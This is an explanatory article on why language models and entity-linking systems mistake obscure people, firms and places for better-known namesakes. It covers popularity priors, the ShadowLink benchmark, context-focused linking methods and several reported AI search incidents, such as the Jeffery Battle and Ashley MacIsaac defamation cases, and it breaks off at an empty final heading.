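# Why language models confuse obscure people and things with famous ones of similar name

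## What it means to confuse two entities with similar names

A language model sometimes answers a question about a little-known person, firm or work with facts about a better-known one with the same or a similar name. Suppose a local historian asks a chatbot who Emelia Earhart was, meaning a schoolteacher (invented for this example) who ran a village library in Nebraska in the 1950s. The chatbot describes an American pilot who flew the Atlantic alone in 1932 and vanished over the Pacific in 1937. Anyone who checked the reply against an encyclopedia would find no errors, because it is accurate about the real pilot, Amelia Earhart, but it contains no facts about the schoolteacher.

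### Names and the things they refer to

An entity is a particular person, organisation, place, work or product. A mention is the string of words a text uses to refer to an entity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why mentions and entities do not correspond one to one. Mentions are ambiguous, so "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and they are variable, so "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team. Entity linking is the task of matching each mention in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, a catalogue of entities such as Wikipedia. Han and Sun (2011) report in *A Generative Entity-Mention Model for Linking Entities with Knowledge Base* that the basketball player Michael Jordan goes by more than ten names and that "Bulls" can refer to more than twenty entities in Wikipedia.

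Two entities with an identical name are namesakes. The usual example in this literature is Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the machine-learning professor at Berkeley. Near-namesakes have names that differ in spelling, or by a middle name or another word, as Amelia and Emelia Earhart do. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, is a common measure of difference in spelling. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025), which describes a system for finding the places a text refers to, uses edit distance to list similar names (such as "Bach" and "Bata" for "Bath"), on the grounds that most disambiguation errors are between entities with very similar names.

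Firms with similar names also get confused. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) lists wrong matches from a project in which a language model cleaned up organisation names as part of a larger matching process. Glofox was matched to Globax, and Southern Hills Eye Care to Southern Hills Health. None of these is a household name, so similar spelling may be enough by itself to cause such errors. A person's name can also be mistaken for another kind of name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that models are more likely to label a human name as a location if it looks like one, and as an organisation if it looks like one.

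Popularity is how much people write or read about an entity. Researchers measure it by counting page views, links to the entity's Wikipedia article, documents that mention the entity, or statements about it in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. By any of these measures, a few entities are very popular and most are obscure. The obscure majority is called the long tail. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% of the sampled entities had fewer than 20 Wikidata statements and only about 5% had 50 or more. *LMEnt* (2025), which measures popularity by hyperlinks, places 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities outside the most popular group. Both figures cover only entities that have an entry, which the Nebraska schoolteacher would not have.

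An overshadowed entity is one that shares its name with a more popular entity. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues introduced the term in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021), and they distinguish overshadowed entities from long-tail ones, which are rarely mentioned. A village with a unique name may be in the long tail without being overshadowed, while the Berkeley professor Michael Jordan is hardly obscure but is overshadowed by the basketball player. Their tests of entity-linking systems showed that obscurity alone is not what makes an entity hard to identify.

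### How a model gets from a name to an answer

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can also take facts from documents supplied with the question. Retrieval means fetching such documents, usually by search, and giving them to the model.

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage separately from recall. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when prompted with the passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning before they answered, they still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions. Storage differed by a few percentage points between popular and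 rare subjects, while recall often differed by more than 25. So facts about an obscure person may be in the weights but be much harder to recall than facts about a famous namesake. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right entity, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrieval systems also have trouble with rare entities.

A model has no direct access to the person behind a name. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a list of numbers, the layers of the network combine these lists, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which a tokenizer may keep whole, and "Emilee", which it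 may split into "Emi" and "lee". Of nearly 500,000 first names in Florida's voter register, only 23,095 were a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers they examined, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. More common names were more likely to be single tokens, even after adjusting for length.

The question about Emelia Earhart therefore differs from one about Amelia Earhart by only a token or two. They share the surname, the words around it, and perhaps part of the first name. In the training text, "Earhart" appears overwhelmingly near mentions of aircraft, so the most likely continuation of "Emelia Earhart was" is probably something about aviation.

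Some evidence from inside a network suggests that models treat slightly different spellings of a name as the same entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity across many prompts. For 99% of the 200 popular entities they tested, the best candidate was in the first six of 28 layers. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same neuron as the correct spelling. When the researchers reversed that neuron's activity, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to about 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. They tested misspellings of a famous name, not the names of real people with similar names, and the effects were weaker in the other six models. Still, a mechanism that links a misspelled name to a famous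 entity would plausibly do the same with the name of a real person who spells it unusually.

### Substitution, merging and invention

Wrong answers about little-known entities can look alike but have different causes. In substitution, the model answers entirely about the wrong entity, as in the Earhart reply, so what it says is true of that other entity. In merging, it combines facts about several entities into a description that fits none of them, although each fact is true of one. For example, the chatbot might have written that Earhart taught school in Nebraska, ran the village library, and crossed the Atlantic alone in 1932. In invention, the model makes up a detail, such as a teaching award that no Earhart ever won.

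General classifications of model error make these distinctions only in part. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting false output, has one category for entities that do not exist and another for made-up claims about real ones. It classes confusion between individuals as faulty inference, along with mistakes such as reversing cause and effect. The difference matters to users because checking facts one at a time can expose an invented award but never a clean substitution of one entity for another.

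It can also be hard to tell from a model's answer which error has occurred. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three current models whether they knew of a specific real person with each of a set of made-up names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes for 5% of the names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20%. The researchers had screened out names shared with notable people, but some names could still have belonged to obscure ones, so some of these claims may be recollections and others inventions.

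A model can also give a well-known person an obscure one's facts, as if the historian had asked about Amelia Earhart and the chatbot had credited her with the village library. It can confuse two people even when it has the facts to tell them apart. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using pairs of very similar scientists. The scientists' names were not necessarily alike, so the results apply to namesakes only by analogy. Each question gave a paragraph that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. In one version of the test, eight model configurations answered between 2.5% and 37% of 2,925 questions wrong. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

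### The prior and the context

A reader who meets an ambiguous name has two things to go on: whom people usually mean by it, and what the surrounding words suggest. The prior is how likely a name is to refer to a given entity before the reader considers the context. The standard way to combine the two is

P(entity | name, context) ∝ P(entity | name) × P(context | entity)

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the probability of finding these surrounding words in a text about that entity.

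This is Bayes' rule with the simplifying assumption that the name and the surrounding words are independent given the entity. In Han and Sun's version, a writer picks an entity, then one of its names, then the words around the name. Under this assumption, the probability of the whole sequence is P(entity) × P(name | entity) × P(context | entity). For a fixed name, the product of the first two factors is proportional to P(entity | name), which gives the formula above.

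Suppose 99 of every 100 uses of a name refer to a famous person and the remaining one refers to an obscure person. The name is more likely to mean the obscure person only if the context is more than 99 times as probable in text about them as in text about the famous person. Suppose the clue "taught at the village school" appears in 20 of every 100 texts about the obscure person and one of every 100 about the famous one. The clue is 20 times as common in texts about the obscure person, but the name is still about five times as likely to refer to the famous one.

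| How many times likelier the context is under the obscure reading | Probability that the name means the obscure bearer |
|---|---|
| 1 (no useful clue) | 1% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 300 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

If one clue favors one entity over another by a factor of 20, and a second, independent clue favors it by a factor of 15, together they favor it by a factor of 300. An identifying phrase in a question helps by adding such clues. For example, Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, attach a short clause about role, employer and field to every name they ask models about, to make clear which person they mean.

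The 99-to-1 figure is realistic. Han and Sun used Wikipedia links to estimate the popularity of the basketball player at 8.21 in a million and that of the Berkeley professor at 0.075 in a million, a ratio of about 109 to 1. Their method for scoring context shows how much evidence is needed to overcome that ratio. It multiplies the probabilities of the words near the name. For each word, it blends the entity's own word frequencies (weight 0.2) with those of general text (weight 0.8), so that one unexpected word cannot rule an entity out. In their illustration, "professor" makes up 0.003 of the words around the Berkeley man and none of those around the player. If it makes up 0.0001 of general text, an assumed figure, the blended probabilities are 0.00068 and 0.00008, so the word shifts the odds toward the professor by a factor of 8.5, far short of 109. On similar assumptions, "Berkeley" shifts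 them by a factor of about 50, and the two words together are enough.

When two names are nearly the same, the spelling is evidence of which person is meant. Han and Sun's system learned that people write "Michael" as "Michael" with probability 0.77 and as "Micheal" with probability 0.000264. Imagine a real but obscure man named Micheal Jordan, and suppose people spell his name correctly just as often. The spelling "Micheal" then favours him over the basketball player Michael Jordan by a factor of about 2,900. If the player is 109 times as popular, the spelling should easily be enough to identify the obscure man. If the player is 100,000 times as popular, "Micheal" is more probably a typo. A small difference in spelling is therefore strong evidence, but a large enough gap in popularity can outweigh it, and that gap is largest for people with almost no written record.

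*On the Temporality of Priors in Entity Linking* (2021) computes this kind of prior by counting how often a name links to a given entity in Wikipedia and dividing by how often the name occurs. The prior depends on both the name and the entity. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) notes that "Trump" most likely means Donald Trump, whereas "Donald" more likely means Donald Duck. A language model contains no such table of counts, so the formula is better used as a yardstick for the model's behaviour than as a description of how it works.

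By that standard, a strong prior is reasonable. *Learning Entity Linking Features for Emerging Entities* (2022) notes that on many real datasets the prior alone picks the right entity more than 80% of the time. A system that ignored it would often mistake famous people for obscure ones. If someone types only "Emelia Earhart", the pilot is a sensible guess. A model errs when it gives too little weight to context that should outweigh the prior, or when it states its guess as if there were no doubt about who was meant.

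Older models clearly underweighted context in some cases where two entities had identical names. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that each belong to a company and to something else. When a short question fit only one meaning, the models chose that meaning 85.4% of the time if it was the one they generally preferred and 74.5% of the time if it was the other. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, they never interpreted the name as the founder, William Boeing. The company's Wikipedia page was only about one and a half times as popular as his, and companies do not have dates of birth, so the formula favors the founder by a wide margin. Hu and colleagues prove that if the prompt does nothing to shift the balance between two candidates, the one more frequent in training wins. Their theorem assumes that the context has no effect,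 so it describes the consequence of the failure but does not explain its cause.

Hidden doubt seems to be the more persistent problem in current models, at least when the model has a text to read. Wang and Song gave three models short passages about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. When a passage gave details such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model replaced them with the celebrity's. When a passage mentioned only choir practice or a vegetable garden, the correct answer was "cannot determine", and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17% of cases. Of the 359 details it supplied, 354 were true of the celebrity. The effect was strongest for figures with sustained public attention (30.7 percentage points, against 7.3 for those with a single month's spike),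 and total page views made no clear difference.

In the same test, the rate was only about 1% for names one edit away from the famous one, though the models could recognize the resemblance. When a separate prompt asked whether an unfamiliar name closely resembled that of a real person, they named the famous figure for 66% to 95% of these names. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate for exact names also depended on the instructions. It rose from 17% to 29% when the prompt promised a bonus for every definite label, and fell to zero when one sentence warned that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure.

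## Mistaken identity in AI search answers

In Wang and Song's test, each model read one passage about one person. An AI search engine gives its model several web pages at once, and when a name is ambiguous, those pages may be about different people or businesses. This seems to have happened in three incidents between 2023 and 2026. The first involved two men, Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle. In the second, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac shared at least a surname with a man who had a criminal record. In the third, a bakery in Ontario had the same name as one in Illinois. Press reports are a poor guide to how common the error is, and only systematic tests can measure that.

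Google's AI Overviews and the summaries in Microsoft's Bing work in broadly the same way. The search engine finds pages matching the query, and a language model uses them to write a short text, which appears above the ordinary results with links to some of the pages. Errors can enter at several points. A page may be wrong, the search may return an accurate page about somebody else, or the model may treat accurate pages about two people as if they were about one person. The model may also add something it learned in training. Outsiders can see the finished text and the links, but not everything the model read. The text can also change from one search to the next, so a screenshot is often the only record of a bad answer.

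### Jeffery Battle and Jeffrey Leon Battle

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who runs The Aerospace Professor Company and has taught as an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. In 2023, while promoting his autobiography, he learned that Bing and its chatbot were attributing to him the crimes of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a member of the "Portland Seven", a group that the research project Knowing Machines describes as US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The men's first names differ only in the order of two letters, and the professor has no middle name.

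*Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) reproduces Bing's summary as Battle quoted it in his complaint. The first half correctly described the professor's company, military service, teaching post and degrees. The second half began "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", then listed the crimes of seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and added two further years for refusing to testify before a grand jury. This was merging, because the second half was true of a different man. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, calls it "libel by juxtaposition". The word "However" made it worse by presenting the prison sentence as a surprising turn in the professor's life. Two separate entries might have let a reader notice that there were two men.

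All of this wording comes from Battle's complaint, and no court has tested it. *AI & Your Business* (2024), a note on the case by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, gives two more details from the complaint, also untested. The summary linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle, and it carried a notice that AI had generated it from "multiple online sources", which readers could check through the links. A reader who checked the links would have reached an accurate page that seemed to confirm the conviction. Only the spelling, the middle name and the rest of the biography would have shown that the page was about a different man.

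If the complaint is right about the link, the error most likely arose when the summary combined information about two different men. A search for "Jeffery Battle" can reasonably return a page about a Jeffrey Battle, since people often misspell names. An ordinary list of results would show the two men under separate headings, but the summary removed those headings. Some other page may have already mixed up the two men. But Battle said that Microsoft removed the text several times and that it came back with different web addresses or in different places, which fits a system that repeatedly combined the two men better than it fits a single bad page.

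The summary included the professor's nickname and employer, so the software had found the right man. Its error was to treat the convicted man as the same person. The prior alone does not explain this. If the software had simply taken "Jeffery Battle" to mean the better-documented man, the answer would have described only him and would not have mentioned aerospace. Browning writes that the two men have nothing in common apart from their names.

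Battle reported the problem through Bing's form and received a case number, but by early June 2023 he had received only generic acknowledgements. A lawyer's letter of 23 June gave Microsoft until 3 July to respond. On 7 July Battle, representing himself, sued for libel and negligence in federal court in Maryland. He sought $25 million in actual damages, punitive damages and, according to Knowing Machines, the permanent removal of the false information from Bing. He alleged that he had stopped marketing his book and business, risked wrongful detention and needed to move house.

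Microsoft replied that the services agreement for Battle's Microsoft account required him to take such disputes to arbitration. On 23 October 2024 Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby agreed and paused the case until the arbitration was over. She did not decide whether the summary was defamatory or who was responsible for it. Lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner wrote that the public might never learn how the dispute ended.

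### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, is well known in Canada. He has won Juno Awards, and his debut album went double platinum. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert he was to give on the 19th after community members saw false claims about him in an AI Overview. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), MacIsaac said the claims included convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, among other offences, and a listing on the national sex offender registry.

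The convictions belonged to another man, but reports differ on how closely his name matched MacIsaac's. The Canadian Press reported MacIsaac's account that Google had drawn on articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, and National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) refers to a Newfoundland man with the same surname. Futurism's *Fiddled With It*, relaying the Globe and Mail, says the two men had the same name, while Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* reports that MacIsaac believed the names were similar. A shared surname is the best-supported version, but neither The Canadian Press nor the National Post gives the other man's first name, so it is unclear how alike the full names were.

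The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that the false convictions appeared in a summary of MacIsaac's life and career, so this is another case of merging. Press reports quote only fragments of the summary, so its full wording is not public, but there is good independent evidence that it existed. The First Nation apologised publicly, said that its decision had relied on incorrect information from an AI-assisted search, and called the episode "a case of mistaken identity". The National Post searched for MacIsaac's name in May 2026 and found the earlier errors mentioned in Google's AI Overviews.

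MacIsaac's account implies that the articles about the Newfoundland man were accurate. If so, the error was in connecting them to the musician. The search may have made that connection by retrieving the articles for a query about the musician, and the model must at least have failed to correct it. Nobody has published a list of the pages used to generate the Overview, so how much each step contributed is unknown.

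Here an obscure man's record was attached to a famous man, the reverse of the Earhart example, but the same prior can explain both. In the Earhart example, the ambiguous name is in the user's question, whereas in MacIsaac's case the question was probably clear and the ambiguous name was in an article. News stories usually give a full name once and then only the surname. When a model writing about Ashley MacIsaac processes a passage that contains only "MacIsaac", two things favor linking the name to him, because he is the best-known person with that name and the question was about him.

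A system that makes this sort of error would tend to mistake the obscure person for the famous one. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pages that mention a surname are about a musician and five are about an obscure man. A system that joins two pages whenever they are probably about the same person would tend to join the obscure man's pages to the musician's.

| Page the system starts from | Chance that another page with the surname is about the same man | What the system does | Result |
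|---|---|---|---|
| About the musician | 95% | Joins them | Five pages in 100 add the obscure man's facts to the musician's biography |
| About the obscure man | 5% | Keeps them apart | No false facts, though it also misses his other pages |

Every false match this system made would add the obscure man's facts to the musician's biography. A better system would also compare details, and a first name or a home in Newfoundland should usually be enough to tell the two men apart. Nobody outside Google knows whether its software weighs pages in a similar way, and the Battle summary shows that errors can also be about the less-documented person. But many more people search for a famous name than an obscure one, which alone would make errors about famous people more likely to be noticed.

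Newspapers made the same kind of mistake long before AI. Browning recalls that when prosecutors indicted the Arkansas lawyer Eugene Fitzhugh during the Whitewater investigations of the 1990s, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette printed a photograph of another Arkansas lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh, with the story. In 1997, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh because the newspaper had been negligent. The two lawyers shared a surname, a profession and a state, more than MacIsaac and the Newfoundland man are reported to have had in common.

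Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that Google spokesperson Wendy Manton responded in December 2025 by describing AI Overviews as "dynamic and frequently changing" and saying that Google uses cases in which the feature misinterprets web content to improve its systems. According to the National Post, Google also pointed out that the false text no longer appeared. MacIsaac told The Canadian Press, also in December, that Google had apologised, but his later lawsuit alleged that it had neither apologised nor contacted him.

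As a side effect of the correction, MacIsaac's name now comes up in answers about another man's crimes. The National Post found that by May 2026, a search for the Newfoundland man's offences produced an accurate warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable for the text, for the concert that was cancelled because others foreseeably repeated it, and for the product's defective design. One unsettled question was whether Google had published the statement. In 2011, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* that merely linking to a defamatory page is not publishing it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told the National Post that he found it hard to imagine Google using that defence successfully,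 because an AI Overview is Google's own summary of what it finds.

MacIsaac filed a notice ending the suit on 29 July 2026, so no court answered the question. Neither he nor Google immediately responded to requests for comment from The Canadian Press (2026). His claims about Google's conduct remain allegations, though the end of the suit does not show that they were wrong or change the evidence that the text appeared.

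### Anna Mae's Bakery

The third incident involved two businesses, neither of them famous. In July 2026 a Google AI Overview contained a false claim that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close permanently at the end of the month. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026), the software had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois that was closing. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers search advertising, reports that the answer appeared when someone searched for Anna Mae's Bakery.

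The evidence is press reports, a screenshot that the owner, Amanda Herrfort, received on 18 July, and the Illinois bakery's own announcement. Herrfort told CTV News that customers had already begun asking whether she was closing. They may have seen the AI answer, or seen the Illinois announcement and confused the two bakeries themselves.

The answer apparently merged the two bakeries. CTV News and PPC Land both report that it named the Millbank business, which would combine the location of the Ontario bakery with the closure of the Illinois one. If the answer had given only the name "Anna Mae's Bakery" and the closing date, it would have been true of the Illinois shop, and readers in Ontario would have assumed the wrong location. That would have been a substitution, at least for someone who had the Ontario shop in mind. Stating where the closing bakery was would have prevented the confusion.

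The notice was accurate, so a false web page is an unlikely cause. Herrfort said a search for the restaurant's name and website gave normal results, which suggests that Google could find the right pages when the query was specific enough. A search for the name alone may have fetched pages about both bakeries, which the model then combined. Or it may have fetched only the Illinois notice, and the model may have added Millbank from a business listing or from information about the searcher's location. The published accounts fit either explanation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the error came from the search and how much from the model.

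Sustained fame may explain the MacIsaac error, but it cannot explain this one. The Illinois bakery was probably no better known than the Ontario one, but in July 2026 it had news and the Ontario bakery did not. Wang and Song's result about sustained attention concerned what a model had learned in training. A search engine can also fetch a page published a few days ago, so a recent announcement may count for as much as years of fame in a search for a shared name.

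### False accusations without a similar name

AI answers can also make false accusations that don't come from a similar name. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews that he says described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one overview cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but Keene says the Wikipedia article did not mention one. He also says that Google privately apologised and called the statements an unknown error of its AI platform. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true, and on 14 October Keene filed an amended complaint with further alleged examples from that year.

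Nothing in the complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, involves another man named Keene. A plausible source of the error is Larry Hall, a convicted kidnapper and suspected serial killer who is serving a life sentence. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene, while in prison himself, befriended Hall to obtain a confession. Articles about the case mention both men repeatedly, so a model could attach Hall's sentence to Keene even though their names are not similar. If so, the model also merged two people, but because they appear in the same story, and comparing names would not have caught the error.

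Browning describes two similar cases. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had reported the scheme to the authorities. Hood threatened to sue but dropped the matter, partly because a newer version described his role correctly. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI answer that wrongly named it as a defendant in a lawsuit that Minnesota's attorney general had brought against other solar companies. Hood had a real connection to the bribery case, and Google's AI may have linked Wolf River Electric to the lawsuit because it was in the same business as the defendants.

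ChatGPT's claims about Mark Walters, an American radio host, were closer to invention than mistaken identity. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters, and the answer accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights group as its treasurer, a post he never held. When the journalist asked for the text of the complaint, ChatGPT made one up. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's repeated warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Google and Bing also label their summaries as AI-generated, and many of Google's carry a warning that they may include mistakes. Such a warning might lead a reader to doubt an invented accusation, but it doesn't alert them that a real accusation with a real source might be about someone else.

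## How entity-linking systems treat the lesser-known holder of a name

Outsiders could not see how Google's software attributed another man's criminal convictions to Ashley MacIsaac. Entity linking isolates the step that probably went wrong. Every test item has a known answer, so researchers can count how often a system mistakes a lesser-known holder of a name for a better-known one.

### From a mention to an entry

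A linking system finds the mentions in a text, lists the candidates for each (the entries the name could refer to), and scores the candidates to choose one. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, use the example "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days". The candidates include a planet, a chemical element and a singer, and the rest of the sentence fits only the planet.

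Catalogues can hold millions of entries, so the system first makes a short list of candidates. Many systems build this list from a table of Wikipedia links, which records the entries that each phrase has linked to and how often. The same table also supplies the prior. If an obscure entity is missing from the list, the system rules it out before looking at the context.

A system scores the candidates by weighing the prior against the context, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. It can check how well the surrounding words match an entry's description. It can also check coherence, assuming that the entities in a text are related, so a "Jordan" mentioned beside two basketball teams is probably the player. Relying on the prior usually works. In *CADEL* (2026), a collection of Japanese administrative web pages, ranking the matching entries by rough signs of popularity put the right one first 69%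 to 76% of the time.

### The ShadowLink test

A test made from news stories or tweets has the same skew. Most of its names refer to popular entities, so a system can score well by learning little more than the prior. Provatorova and colleagues built the ShadowLink dataset to remove that advantage.

They began with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list entries that people might confuse under a title such as "Smith". From each of 904 such groups, they put the entity with the most links from other Wikipedia pages into a subset called Top, and another, chosen at random, into a subset called Shadow. They took text from the outside web pages that each entry cites, because many language models have trained on Wikipedia. To be sure which entity the text was about, they searched those pages for the entity's full name and then replaced it with the group's title, so "John Smith" and "Paul Smith"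 both became "Smith". The snippets average 29 words and are usually a single sentence.

Two more subsets serve as controls. Tail contains 904 entities with at most 56 incoming links each, the median for Shadow. These entities are therefore at least as obscure as a typical Shadow entity, but most have distinctive names, so comparing the two subsets separates the effect of obscurity from the effect of sharing a name. Neutral puts each of the 904 shared names into seven generic sentences that could be about anyone, such as one in which the speaker remembers Smith.

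To check that the snippets held enough information, two people independently read 91 of them and either chose between the Top and the Shadow entity or marked the snippet as too vague. At least one reader marked 14 as too vague. On the rest, the two averaged 0.95 for Top entities and 0.96 for Shadow entities, so popularity made no visible difference to their scores.

The researchers then ran eight linking systems. They marked the mentions in advance, so the test covered only listing and scoring candidate entries, and each system could choose any entry in its catalogue. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all mentions that it links correctly. The F-score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is high only when both are high.

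| System | F-score on Top | F-score on Shadow | F-score on Tail | Precision on Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| TagMe 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| WAT | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| AGDISTIS/MAG | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia Spotlight | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| FOX | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

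No system scored above 0.35 on Shadow, the set of overshadowed entities, and all eight had their highest precision on Tail, the set of obscure entities with distinctive names. Precision matters because several systems often gave no answer. DBpedia Spotlight linked few Tail mentions but got 97% of those right. GENRE and REL almost always answered, and both were right on more than nine in ten Tail mentions. On Shadow, GENRE was right only about a quarter of the time and REL about a fifth. Obscurity alone therefore caused these two systems few errors. Sharing a name also made famous entities harder to link, since no system scored above 0.57 on Top, the set of famous entities.

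The human scores are not a fair upper limit for the systems, because the readers chose between two entries while the systems chose from a whole catalogue. The human scores also exclude snippets that a reader found too vague.

### Finding a system's default

A system that gets a Shadow snippet wrong may have ignored the context, or used it and still chosen the wrong entry. The Neutral sentences help distinguish these cases. They contain no useful clue, so the entry a system picks for "Smith" in them is the one it favours from the name alone. If it picks the same entry for a Shadow snippet, the context has not changed its answer.

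Provatorova and colleagues made this comparison for four systems. REL gave a wrong answer for 79% of Shadow snippets, and for 51% of the snippets the wrong answer was its default. The default accounts for 65% of REL's wrong answers, compared with 67% for WAT, 59% for GENRE and 34% for AIDA. They attribute most Shadow errors to the prior, which is true of REL, WAT and GENRE but not of AIDA, which did best. AIDA compares the candidates for all the mentions in a text and looks for a set that fits together. Most of its wrong answers differed from its default, so it was using the context, but often incorrectly.

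These shares only estimate the prior's effect. Some snippets were too vague to help anyone, and falling back on a default is reasonable in those cases. A system's default also may not be the entry with the most links. When GENRE gave its default for a Top snippet, it was wrong about two times in three, so link counts are only a rough guide to a trained system's default.

GENRE, REL and WAT made a less excusable error on a snippet about Michael Jordan the scientist. All three linked the name to the basketball player, even when given a longer text in which they correctly linked the phrase "machine learning". WAT's confidence scores were lower on the Neutral sentences, so a user could have filtered out its guesses, but REL's and GENRE's scores were no use for this.

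ShadowLink tests only identical names, because the researchers replaced each name with a shared string. The original web pages had "John Smith" and "Paul Smith", which a reader could tell apart without context. The design is realistic for articles that use only a surname, as may have happened in MacIsaac's case. It does not cover similar names such as Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle, or people who have no entry, for whom the system would have no right answer to choose.

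### Giving context more weight

If the prior causes so many errors, one remedy is to score candidates without it. Provatorova, Tedeschi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Focusing on Context is NICE*, with a method that relies on context. A classifier predicts the three most likely types for the mention, such as person or place, and the method discards candidates of other types. This classifier had extra training on two million examples in which the right answer was not the most popular candidate. A neural network then rates how well each remaining candidate's Wikipedia description matches the mention in its sentence.

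The third kind of context is coherence. The method starts with the mention that has the fewest candidates and settles it using the neural network's rating. It then moves to the next least ambiguous mention, and scores each candidate e as

score(e) = 0.7 × (relatedness of e to the closest entity already settled) + 0.3 × (match between e and the sentence)

Two entities count as closely related if many of the same Wikipedia pages link to both. In "Michael Jordan published a paper on machine learning", the method would probably link "machine learning" to its entity first, and the professor is much more closely related to that subject than the player is. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gave the best results on a development set of 100 Top and 100 Shadow entities.

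NICE scored 58.3 on Shadow and 77.2 on Top (F-scores, out of 100). The best existing system on Shadow, Babelfy, scored 52.9, and REL scored 31.5. These figures cover only snippets whose candidate list contained the right entry, 491 for Shadow and 614 for Top. If the researchers started from the usual 904 of each, the list lacked the right entry for 46% of Shadow entities and 32% of Top ones, and a better method of scoring candidates could not recover them.

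Favouring context hurt performance on ordinary news articles, where NICE scored 80.4 and GENRE 93.3. A version that used only the type filter and coherence scored highest on Shadow, at 59.9, but fell to 71.9 on news. The researchers suggest two causes. They had tuned the type filter to overshadowed entities, and on ShadowLink the method could also use common nouns such as "paper" as clues, whereas the news test supplied only proper names. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found a similar trade-off in historical texts: one way of improving a system's overall accuracy also made it favour popular entities. Ruling out candidates with an impossible type or date reduced that bias. For example, a famous composer born in 1900 cannot be the subject of a letter from 1850.

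### Language models as the judge

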